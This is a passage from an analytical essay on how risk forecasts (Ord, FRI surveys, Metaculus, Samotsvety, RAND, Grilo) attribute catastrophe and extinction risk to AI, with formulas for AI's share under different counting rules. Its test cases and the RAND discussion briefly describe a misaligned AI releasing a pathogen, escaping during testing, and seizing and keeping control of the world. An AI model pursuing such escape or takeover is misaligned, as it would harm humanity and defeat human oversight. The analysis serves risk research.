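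The first two rows differ by 1.2 percentage points, which is roughly how much the median expert thought this ability would add to the yearly risk. If that is right, about four in five such epidemics in a world with the ability would not have happened without it. This method doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular attack was "caused by AI", and the epidemic is still counted under pandemics. It also allows for AI's protective effects, since an expert who thinks the same models would speed up vaccine development can give a lower conditional forecast.

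The 0.3% is an overall forecast, though, so it already includes some chance that AI gains the ability. Suppose an expert gave a 10% chance that AI would match the virologists in early 2026, the date the question assumed. Those futures would contribute 0.15 percentage points to the overall risk (10% of 1.5%). The other 90% would have to contribute the remaining 0.15 points, so the risk in them would be about 0.17%. For this expert, the ability would multiply the risk by nine rather than five. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, so the correction is probably small for most of them, but the published medians don't show how small.

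The experts were wrong about when AI would match the top virologists on the test. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that they should now put the risk at about 1.5%. But someone who had expected only a very dangerous AI to pass the test might reasonably conclude from o3's result that the test was a poor measure of danger.

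*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory work related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6% of people completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the language model group. The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group to complete them.

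After seeing the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size seems sensible because the trial had so few successes (the percentages fit five people in one group and four in the other) that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and AI companies have since released more capable models.

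Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with a language model and only 5% without one. The median outbreak forecast rose to 0.7%, about twice the original figure, although the novices' success rate was five times as high with a model as without. Forecasters evidently thought that the main obstacles to an attack are something other than a lack of laboratory skill, such as how few people want to carry one out.

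This method suits case B, in which terrorists make a pathogen with a chatbot's help. It suits case A less well, because Parry and colleagues count accidental and deliberate releases as human-caused, and a release by a misaligned AI may fit neither category. The same difficulty may arise in the tournament's questions about particular routes.

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% measures how much the safeguards would reduce the risk, which is not quite the same as how much AI had added to it, because screening orders for genetic material would also stop some attackers who had never used a chatbot.

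These numbers are estimates of the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, not of extinction risk. If that risk stayed at 1.5% from 2028 to 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 67%. The tournament's biorisk experts gave only a 3% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100. Both figures can be reasonable because the tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at the death of a tenth of humanity, about 8,000 times as many people.

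### AI's part in a catastrophe from any cause

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that meets the tournament's higher threshold, first from AI and then from any cause.

The experts gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%.

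The second question covers catastrophes from any cause, including the AI catastrophes in the first. The total is therefore not a sum of separate estimates, and double counting can't inflate it. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate for any cause was 15%. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each person attributed to AI. The median share among experts was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

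The experts seem to have added the extra danger from faster progress, including any extra pandemics and wars, to their AI estimates and left their estimates of other risks about the same. As a rough check, an expert who gave AI 2% in the slow scenario, and thought this was 30% of the total, would put the total at about 6.7%, leaving 4.7% for everything else. The medians in the rapid scenario leave 5%. Medians don't have to add up the way one expert's estimates do, so the match may be luck.

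Respondents still had to decide which catastrophes to attribute to AI. In its summary, the institute calls these catastrophes "AI-related" in some places and "directly caused by AI" in another. A war over AI leadership, as in case D, fits the first description much better than the second. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others rejected that idea and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. So part of the disagreement about AI's share may be about what counts as an AI catastrophe, with both sides expecting much the same wars and pandemics.

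Comparing the total risk in the two scenarios would avoid the problem, because the difference would include all the risk that faster AI progress adds and prevents, regardless of how it is classified. However, the institute's summary gives the total only for the rapid scenario.

### Questions that name a principal cause

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* asks forecasters to assume that a global catastrophe has happened and estimate the probability that a particular cause was responsible. Each estimate is therefore that cause's share of the risk. In June 2026, the estimate for "an artificial intelligence failure-mode" was 25%, from 468 forecasters. On a separate question about "other risks", the estimate was 20.6% in late 2024, from only 30 forecasters.

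A catastrophe here means that the human population falls by at least 10% within five years. This threshold is slightly harder to reach than the tournament's, because births can offset some of the deaths. According to the wording quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the catastrophe must be one "resulting principally from the deployment of some" AI system.

The word "principally" helps classify an event that has two causes. In case B, most people would say that the attack resulted principally from the terrorists' decision to kill, so it would not count as an AI catastrophe. The question's title also supports excluding it, since a chatbot that obeys its user has not failed in the ordinary sense. Case D would probably not count either, because the states go to war over AI, which doesn't require any AI system to act.

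The word doesn't help much when one cause uses the other. In case A, the misaligned AI is the principal agent and the pathogen is the principal means of killing, and neither makes the other less important. If a question about engineered pathogens had the same wording, a forecaster could answer yes to both questions. It is also unclear whether case A counts as "deployment", because an AI might escape while its makers were still testing it.

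Forecasters could classify Case C either way. Somebody deployed the warning system and it failed, but a forecaster could still put the main blame on people. A but-for test like the tournament's would count both the system and the people as causes. Under a principal-cause rule, forecasters must choose one, which prevents double counting only if they all make the same choice on every question.

Metaculus also has questions about extinction. One is whether AI will "cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals" before 2100, with a forecast of 2%. Its title uses "cause" without "principally". Another, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), names no cause. It covers extinction within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and 142 forecasters put the probability at 2%.

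A time limit is easier to judge than a cause, but it includes events that AI didn't cause and leaves out some that it did. An asteroid that struck four years after such an AI arrived would count, but a plague that the AI released in the seventh year would not. Including unrelated events hardly matters for extinction, since natural causes are so unlikely to kill everyone in any five years. Leaving out later events could matter a lot if an AI waited before attacking.

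### Counting one event under every heading

Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various dangers would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Samotsvety (2024) explicitly counts an event with several causes under each of them. For example, a biological weapon that an AI invents and someone uses in a third world war counts under AI, biological weapons and world war.

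By this rule, case A belongs under AI and probably under biological weapons, and case C under AI and war. The combined estimates were 23% for war, 12% for a world war, 10% for AI and 2.2% for biological weapons. Readers know that these categories overlap and shouldn't be added up, but they can't work out the total without knowing the size of the overlap. For example, the chance of a disaster from AI or war could be from 23%, if every AI disaster is also a war, to 33%, if none is.

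Even with the rule, some forecasters were unsure what to count. One wrote that war was fairly likely to result from superintelligence, but was "not sure whether AI-caused wars count" under AI. Another found it hard to say whether a takeover by a misaligned AI would count as a war. A third counted wars fought with AI and showed the calculation, which started from a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, then gave a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't. Those figures combine to a 40% chance of a million deaths from AI, the highest of the six AI estimates, which went as low as 1%.

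Much of that gap must come from different expectations about AI, but the comments suggest that some of it comes from different ideas about what to count. Only three people gave estimates for biological weapons, all between 2% and 2.5%. One comment on these estimates was that AI would make "absurd kinds of bio attacks" possible, so at least one forecaster was considering AI under biological weapons too.

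### Starting from the means of killing

Another approach starts with AI and divides its risks into smaller groups. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, including the misuse of AI in weapons. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The threshold for a catastrophic outcome is low. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or less tangible harm to civilisation would each count, so a very expensive cyberattack would qualify even if it killed no one. The list would count a pandemic made with a chatbot's help as an AI risk, but it has no entries for pandemics or wars without AI, so it can't show AI's share of the total risk from either.

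In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation considered separately whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, wrote about it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom", which treats them as separate from AI, though the study was about AI causing them.

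According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the research concluded that extinction by AI is possible but extremely difficult, that AI is unlikely to cause it through nuclear war or climate change, and that pandemics are a bigger threat. Vermeer doesn't want to stop AI research, but wants stronger safety measures and better planning for the risks.

The conclusion about nuclear weapons should apply however the war starts, because a warhead does the same damage whether an AI, a general or a faulty sensor triggers the launch. It therefore supports the view that cases C and D add little to the risk of extinction. The conclusion about pathogens is harder to apply to a misaligned AI, which could follow one plague with another in a way that terrorists probably couldn't.

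The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a broader version of this objection. An AI that had already taken control could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to build weapons and then use them against everybody. It would need little technology, as past genocides show, and if it kept control, it would have billions of years to finish.

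This objection shifts the question from weapons to whether an AI can take control of the world and keep it. If it can, the limits of any single weapon hardly matter, because the AI can combine several or invent others. RAND's approach is good for testing whether one kind of attack could kill everyone, and it can correct the assumption that a full nuclear exchange obviously would. But it gives no probabilities, and ruling out three routes separately doesn't rule out an AI killing everyone by using all of them.

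### Nuclear risk by adversary

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The survey divides the risk by who fights whom.

The survey's main breakdown covers five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The experts spread the risk fairly evenly among them. This breakdown puts a war that begins with an AI's false alarm in the same category as a war between the same sides in which AI plays no part, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution.

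Williams and colleagues also collected conditional forecasts, which a similar study of AI would need. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If an expert puts the overall risk at 5%, and at 10% if China invades, futures with an invasion contribute 2.5 percentage points. The other three-quarters of futures contribute the remaining 2.5, so the risk without an invasion is about 3.3%, and ruling out an invasion would remove a third of the overall risk. The same calculation for case C would need the chance that a nuclear state comes to rely on AI for its warnings and the risk of catastrophe if it does. The study's summary does not discuss any event of this kind.

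One of them does bear on case D, however, because of the fear that a rival's AI could find missile submarines. Williams and colleagues asked what would happen to the risk if such submarines became easier to detect, and the median respondent's forecast didn't change. That is some evidence against this route to war, but it doesn't cover the other routes in case D.

There is also weak evidence about case C. The median expert thought the risk would fall by 20% if every nuclear state reviewed its systems for ways that accidental or inadvertent use could happen, while superforecasters said 10%. These experts evidently thought mistakes account for a noticeable part of nuclear risk, and an AI's false alarm would be one such mistake. The estimates don't show how many of the mistakes they imagined involved AI.

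### How a catastrophe starts, spreads and finishes

Every design so far has given an event one label or several labels of the same kind. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives each extinction risk three labels, one for each stage at which people might stop it.

- Origin is how the harm starts. A natural risk involves no people. If a small group starts the harm, the risk is unseen when they didn't know of the danger, an accident when they knew but didn't intend it, and malicious when they intended it. The matching labels for large groups are latent, commons and conflict.
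- Scaling is how the harm becomes global. It may be large from the beginning, as with an asteroid. It may grow through leverage, meaning one or a few huge steps, or by cascading through many smaller ones, as an epidemic does.
- Endgame is how the harm reaches the last survivors. It may be everywhere at once (ubiquity), travel with people (vector) or come from someone who is trying to reach everybody (agency). It may also finish humanity indirectly, by ruining the environment (habitat) or by destroying an ability that people need in order to survive in the long run (capability).

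The four test cases would have these labels if they ended in extinction:

| Case | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a misaligned AI releases a pathogen | Unseen or accident | Cascading | Vector, or agency if the AI hunts survivors |
| B: terrorists make a pathogen with a chatbot's help | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| C: a faulty AI warning system sets off a nuclear exchange | Accident | Leverage | Habitat or capability |
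| D: states go to nuclear war over AI leadership | Conflict | Leverage | Habitat or capability |

The scheme removes the main difficulty with case A. The AI and the pathogen no longer have to share one category, because the pathogen explains how the harm spreads and the AI may explain how it finishes. The origin label is less obvious. It depends on what the people involved know and intend, so the AI's wish to kill doesn't make the risk malicious. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues label a similar case, an AI that improves itself unexpectedly and then kills everyone, as unseen, because nobody in 2020 knew of an algorithm that could behave that way. Developers have now had years of warnings about misaligned AI, so "accident" seems a better label than "unseen".

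The scheme's labels don't show AI's role in cases B and C. Two of the paper's own examples, neither of which involves AI, are terrorists who release an engineered virus and a false alarm that leads to nuclear war and then nuclear winter. The first has the same labels as case B, and the second has the same labels as case C with a nuclear winter. Adding a chatbot or replacing the old warning system with an AI therefore changes nothing in the table. To measure AI's contribution, a researcher would have to record separately whether AI made each stage more likely.

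The paper's formula shows what such a record could look like. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe at all, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone. With invented values of 10%, 10% and 1%, p is 0.01%. If AI doubled only the first, by helping more attackers succeed, p would double to 0.02%.

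If AI doubled all three, p would be 0.08%, eight times as high as without AI. Removing AI's effect from any one stage would halve the risk, so half the risk could be attributed to AI's effect on each stage, and the three shares would add up to 150%. Removing AI altogether would eliminate seven-eighths of the risk. It therefore makes little sense to divide AI's contribution into separate amounts for starting, spreading and finishing a catastrophe. Ord's risk factors overlap in the same way.

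The formula also shows why multiplication can't turn the 2025 epidemic study's result into an extinction estimate. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people has passed the first stage and perhaps part of the second. A fivefold rise in such epidemics would raise extinction risk fivefold only if the extra ones were as likely as the others to go on to kill everyone. Many of the extra ones would come from novices copying a known virus such as influenza, and those seem much less likely to kill everyone than a pathogen that a state laboratory or a misaligned AI had designed to do it.

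## How far AI's share moves under each way of counting

Readers who don't know where a forecaster put AI-enabled pandemics and wars can still work out how much the placement affects AI's share of the total risk. They need three probabilities: the AI line (r), the sum of all the lines (S), and AI-enabled pandemics and wars (x). Ord, the Oxford survey and the tournament don't give a value for x, so any figure for it is a guess, and it is useful to find out how much AI's share changes with that guess.

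AI's share here means the fraction of total risk that comes from AI when every AI-enabled pandemic and war counts as AI risk, whichever category the forecaster listed it under.

### The four formulas

| Where the forecaster counted the AI-enabled events | AI's share, including those events |
|---|---|
| On the AI line only | r / S |
| On the pandemic or war line only | (r + x) / S |
| On both lines | r / (S − x) |
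| On neither line | (r + x) / (S + x) |

If the events appear only on the AI line, the AI figure r includes them and the sum S counts them once, so both are right. If they appear only on the pandemic or war line, S is right but r is too small by x. If they appear on both lines, r is right but S is too large by x, because it counts them twice. If they appear on neither, r and S are both too small by x.

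Most readers would divide the AI line by the sum, S. This gives the lowest of the four answers, so it is either right or too low. The answer is highest if the forecaster counted AI-enabled pandemics and wars, with total probability x, only as pandemics or wars. Correcting for this raises AI's share by x/S. When x is small, correcting for double counting raises the share by about x/S times AI's existing share, and correcting for omission raises it by about x/S times the share of everything else. If AI already makes up about half of the sum, these two corrections are therefore about equal, and each is about half as large as the correction for putting the events on the wrong line.

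One list can contain all of these at once. If b is the probability of AI-enabled events on the pandemic or war line only, c of those on both lines, and d of those on neither, the general formula is:

AI's share = (r + b + d) / (S − c + d)

The probability a reader enters for events on the pandemic line can't exceed that line's total, and the probability for events on both lines can't exceed the smaller of the two totals, so only d has no such upper limit.

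If the forecaster estimated the total (T) separately, it should count each event once, however many lines the event fits. AI's share is then r/T if the AI line includes the AI-enabled events and (r + x)/T if it doesn't. But an event the forecaster never thought of will be missing from the total as well as from the individual lines.

Adding the lines is also only an approximation, because separate catastrophes can happen in the same future. The error is tiny for small risks (two independent risks of 1% combine to 1.99%) but grows with their size. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post that criticizes most existing estimates, ends with its author's own guesses of 50% for AI and about 4.9% for six other risks together. These add up to 54.9%, but if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 52.4%. AI's 50% is 91% of the sum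 and 95% of the combined risk.

### Ord's table

Ord's eleven lines add up to about 19.0%, against his stated total of 16.7%, but the gap is no proof of double counting. Independent risks of these sizes would combine to 17.8%, and anything from 15.4% to 18.2% rounds to 1 in 6. (The lines for AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks add up to exactly 1 in 6 by themselves, presumably by coincidence.)

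Before any event is moved to another line, AI accounts for 53% of the sum, 56% of the combined risk if the lines are independent, and 60% of the stated total. With independent risks, making AI safe would cut the total from 17.8% to 8.7%, a fall of 51%. This is less than AI's 56% share because some of the futures that avoided an AI catastrophe would suffer a different one.

The next table uses the sum and sets x to 1 percentage point, then to 3.3 points, the full figure for engineered pandemics.

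| Where Ord counted the AI-enabled events | AI's share if x is 1 point | AI's share if x is 3.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI line only | 53% | 53% |
| On the pandemic or war line only | 58% | 70% |
| On both lines | 56% | 64% |
| On neither line | 55% | 60% |

Ord seems to have counted a plague caused by a misaligned AI under AI only, which needs no correction. He seems to have counted the other three test cases under pandemics or nuclear war, so the row with 58% and 70% applies to them.

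The 70% figure is extreme because it holds only if AI is necessary for every engineered pandemic that destroys humanity's potential, but a slightly lower figure isn't absurd. The median expert's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* implied that AI could become necessary for about four in five large human-caused epidemics. If the same fraction held for Ord's far worse pandemics, x would be about 2.7 points and AI's share 67%.

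Reclassifying wars barely changes AI's share. Counting the entire nuclear line as AI risk raises the share by half a percentage point, and also counting the entire engineered pandemics line raises it to 71%, the highest share possible from relabelling those two lines.

With Ord's stated total as the denominator, AI's share is 66% if one percentage point of pandemic risk is added to AI and 80% if the whole pandemic line is. Switching between the sum and the stated total therefore changes AI's share about as much as counting a percentage point or so of pandemic risk as AI risk.

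The factor-of-3 uncertainty in the caption that Aird quotes affects AI's share more than either. If every event stayed on its line and the other estimates did not change, AI's share of the sum would be 27% with the AI line at 3.3% and 77% with it at 30%.

### The Oxford survey

The eight estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom reported add up to 17.58%, or 16.58% without the duplicate figure for nuclear wars. Their stated total is 19%. AI's 5% is 26% of the stated total, 28% of the full sum and 30% of the sum without the duplicate.

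This list certainly counts some events more than once, yet its entries add up to less than its total, so a sum below the total doesn't show that a list counts each event only once.

If the whole 4% for all wars were already counted under nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and engineered pathogens, the true sum would be 13.58% and AI's share would be 37%. This is the highest share that this kind of overlap could produce, and the real figure is probably between 30% and 37%.

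AI-enabled events can move the share further. Starting from the sum of 16.58%, these are the results of counting such events as AI risk:

| Adjustment | AI's share |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 1 point of pandemics was on both the AI and pandemic lines | 32% |
| All nuclear wars (1 point) count as AI risk | 36% |
| All engineered pandemics (2 points) count as AI risk | 42% |
| Both of those lines count as AI risk | 48% |

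The classification of nuclear wars matters more here than in Ord's table. Counting the nuclear line toward AI adds six percentage points to AI's share, compared with only half a point in his. The participants' estimate for extinction through nuclear war was ten times Ord's later estimate for an existential catastrophe from it, and their estimate for AI was half of his.

### The tournament's superforecasters

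The superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, the two kinds of pathogen and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1%, so AI's 0.38% is 38% of that overall estimate, or 81% of the sum of the separate estimates.

The choice of total changes AI's share by 43 points, while reclassifying AI-enabled events could change it by at most 8. Even if AI were responsible for every extinction by nuclear weapons or an engineered pathogen, moving both lines to AI would raise its share of the stated total only from 38% to 46%. Anyone who quotes a figure for AI's share of these forecasters' extinction risk should therefore first say which total they divided by.

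Even the 1% median is imprecise. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results pointed out that the upper end of the median's 95% confidence interval is twice the lower end.

For catastrophe, the choice of total makes little difference to AI's share, but a modest error in classification matters far more than it does for extinction. The lines add up to 7.98% and the stated total is 9.05%, so AI's share is 27% or 24%. The nuclear line is large, at 4%. If AI were necessary for a quarter of those nuclear catastrophes, and the superforecasters had counted them only under nuclear weapons, reclassifying them would move one percentage point to AI and raise its share of the stated total from 24% to 35%. Moving the whole nuclear line would raise it to 68%, and also moving engineered pathogens would raise it to 77%. Nobody has argued that AI is necessary for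 every nuclear catastrophe, and the scenario that the teams mentioned most often, Russia using nuclear weapons over Ukraine, doesn't need AI.

AI's share also depends heavily on the deadline. Dividing the superforecasters' medians, as Hadshar reports them, by their stated total for each date gives these shares:

| By the end of | AI's share of catastrophe | Nuclear weapons' share of catastrophe | AI's share of extinction | Nuclear weapons' share of extinction |
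|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 59% | 1% | 10% |
| 2050 | 19% | 48% | 10% | 3% |
| 2100 | 24% | 44% | 38% | 7% |

AI goes from a negligible part of the risk to a large one without any change in the rules. Most of the superforecasters' AI risk is late, while nuclear weapons have been ready to use the whole time. Ord's estimates run to about 2120, so if the same pattern held in his mind, part of the difference between his 60% and the superforecasters' 38% could come from the extra twenty years. (The rest would have to come from real disagreement and from Ord's broader definition of the outcome.)

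### Why medians need not add up

The superforecasters' estimates for individual causes add up to less than half of their total extinction risk. Some of the gap may come from events not assigned to any cause, perhaps because the tournament never asked about them, but the same gap can appear even when every forecaster has assigned every event.

Suppose three forecasters each estimate the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Each gives 3% to a different risk and 0.1% to each of the other two, so each forecaster's total is 3.2%, and the median total is also 3.2%. The median for each risk, however, is 0.1%, and the three medians add up to 0.3%. That is about nine-tenths lower than the median total, even though each forecaster's total is fully divided among the three risks.

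The medians for individual risks can just as easily add up to more than the median total. Suppose three forecasters each give 0.1% to a different risk and 3% to each of the other two. Each forecaster's total is 6.1%, but the median for each risk is 3%. Those medians add up to 9%, which looks like double counting even though no forecaster counted anything twice.

The superforecasters gave their pathogen forecasts in a separate survey, which fewer of them completed. Those who did may have changed their minds between the surveys or used small numbers differently in each. Forecasters who estimate the total directly may also write down a round number, such as 1%, without adding up the separate risks.

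The experts' medians are even harder to add, because different groups of experts supplied the lines and the total. The lines add up to at least 23.85% for catastrophe, against a total of 20%, and about 4.6% for extinction, against a total of 6%. Taken at face value, this would mean that the experts double counted catastrophes but left extinctions off the list, which would be odd because every extinction is also a catastrophe. The difference in groups is the simplest explanation for the mismatch.

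AI's share of the experts' forecasts depends on whether it is measured against the total or the sum. For catastrophe, it is 60% of the total and 50% of the sum, and for extinction, it is 50% of the total and 66% of the sum. The share also changes with the choice of experts, even for a small risk. The nuclear specialists gave a median of 0.55% for extinction by nuclear weapons, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 44 experts from other fields gave 0.19%. Using the lower figure raises AI's share of the extinction sum from 66% to 71%.

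If the same people answer two questions, and each gives the narrower outcome a probability no higher than the broader one, the medians must follow the same order. *Is it so much to ask* describes a 2023 survey of AI experts in which they didn't. The median probability that people would fail to control AI, causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, was higher than the median probability that AI advances would cause the same result in any way. Either some respondents contradicted themselves or different people answered the two questions. A sum of medians, by contrast, can differ from the median total even when the same people answer every question consistently.

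### Averages that do add up

Means, unlike medians, are guaranteed to add up to the mean total if the same people answer every question and each person's lines add up to their own total.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, calculated several kinds of average from the individual forecasts. Grilo pooled the superforecasters and experts, converted each forecast of extinction by 2100 into a constant yearly risk over 78 years, and left out forecasts of zero. The geometric mean in the table is the *n*th root of the product of *n* forecasts, which keeps a few high forecasts from dominating. The last two columns are ratios calculated from Grilo's figures.

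| Average of yearly risk | Total | AI | Nuclear weapons | Natural causes except pathogens | AI's share of the total | All three lines' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0287% | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 0.000064% | 45% | 50% |
| Mean | 0.165% | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 0.0084% | 73% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0136% | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 0.000047% | 40% | 48% |

The three lines leave out half of the total when medians are used, but only a tenth when means are used. Extinction by pathogens, which the main tournament didn't ask about, could account for some of that tenth. This is fairly good evidence that most of the gap in the medians comes from using medians, and it leaves much less room for a large class of extinctions that the forecasters believed in but had no line for.

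The 73% figure is an unreliable estimate of AI's true share because it relies on means, which depend heavily on their highest values. The highest AI forecast was 3.19% a year, equivalent to a 92% chance of extinction by 2100, and it accounts for about a sixth of the AI mean. The mean for natural causes depends even more on one extreme answer. At least one person put the yearly risk at 0.885%, or about 50% by 2100, which is surprisingly high for risks such as asteroids and volcanoes. A single answer of that size accounts for about 70% of the natural-causes mean. Perhaps this person misread the question, or wrote 50% to mean "no idea".

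Converting forecasts to yearly risk gives high forecasts even more weight. Spreading 92% evenly over 78 years would give about 1.2% a year, but a constant yearly risk has to be 3.19% to reach 92%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. For a forecast of 1%, the two methods give almost the same result.

Leaving out forecasts of exactly zero raises AI's share of the mean total only from 72% to 73%. Seven of 163 forecasters gave a zero for extinction from AI, and five of 157 gave one for extinction from any cause. Grilo considers these forecasts unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident, but supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low number. The geometric mean can't include zeros, because a single one would make the whole average zero.

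Grilo's main finding was that the forecasters disagreed widely. With zeros excluded, the 95th-percentile forecast for AI extinction was 489,000 times the 5th-percentile forecast. Switching between Grilo's averages changes the AI figure by a factor of about 22 at most, which is enough to move AI's share from 40% to 73% but small compared with the spread of forecasts.

### Sorting by what kills

The adjustments so far move events towards AI. A reader who sorts catastrophes by what kills people would instead move a plague caused by an AI to the pandemic line and a nuclear attack by an AI to the nuclear line. If y is the probability of such events and they are now only on the AI line, AI's share falls from r/S to (r − y)/S. If they are already on both lines, taking them off the AI line also removes the duplicate from the sum, and the share becomes (r − y)/(S − y).

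Ord gives no breakdown of how unaligned AI might destroy humanity's potential, but a hypothetical split shows how much classification matters. If half of his 10% for unaligned AI came from takeovers in which the AI used pathogens or nuclear weapons, counting those five percentage points under engineered pandemics and nuclear war instead would cut AI's share of the summed risks from 53% to 26%. The combined share of those two categories would rise from 18% to 44%. Readers would then see weapons as a larger danger than AI, although the table would describe the same futures.

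In Ord's table, more risk could move out of the AI line than into it. The lines for engineered pandemics and nuclear war contain only 3.4 percentage points that could move to AI, while the AI line contains ten that could move away. Not all ten could move, because if an AI took permanent control without killing many people, the event would not fit on the line for any weapon. In the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe, more risk could move into the AI line than out of it, since the lines for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens contain 4.8 points and the AI line only 2.1.
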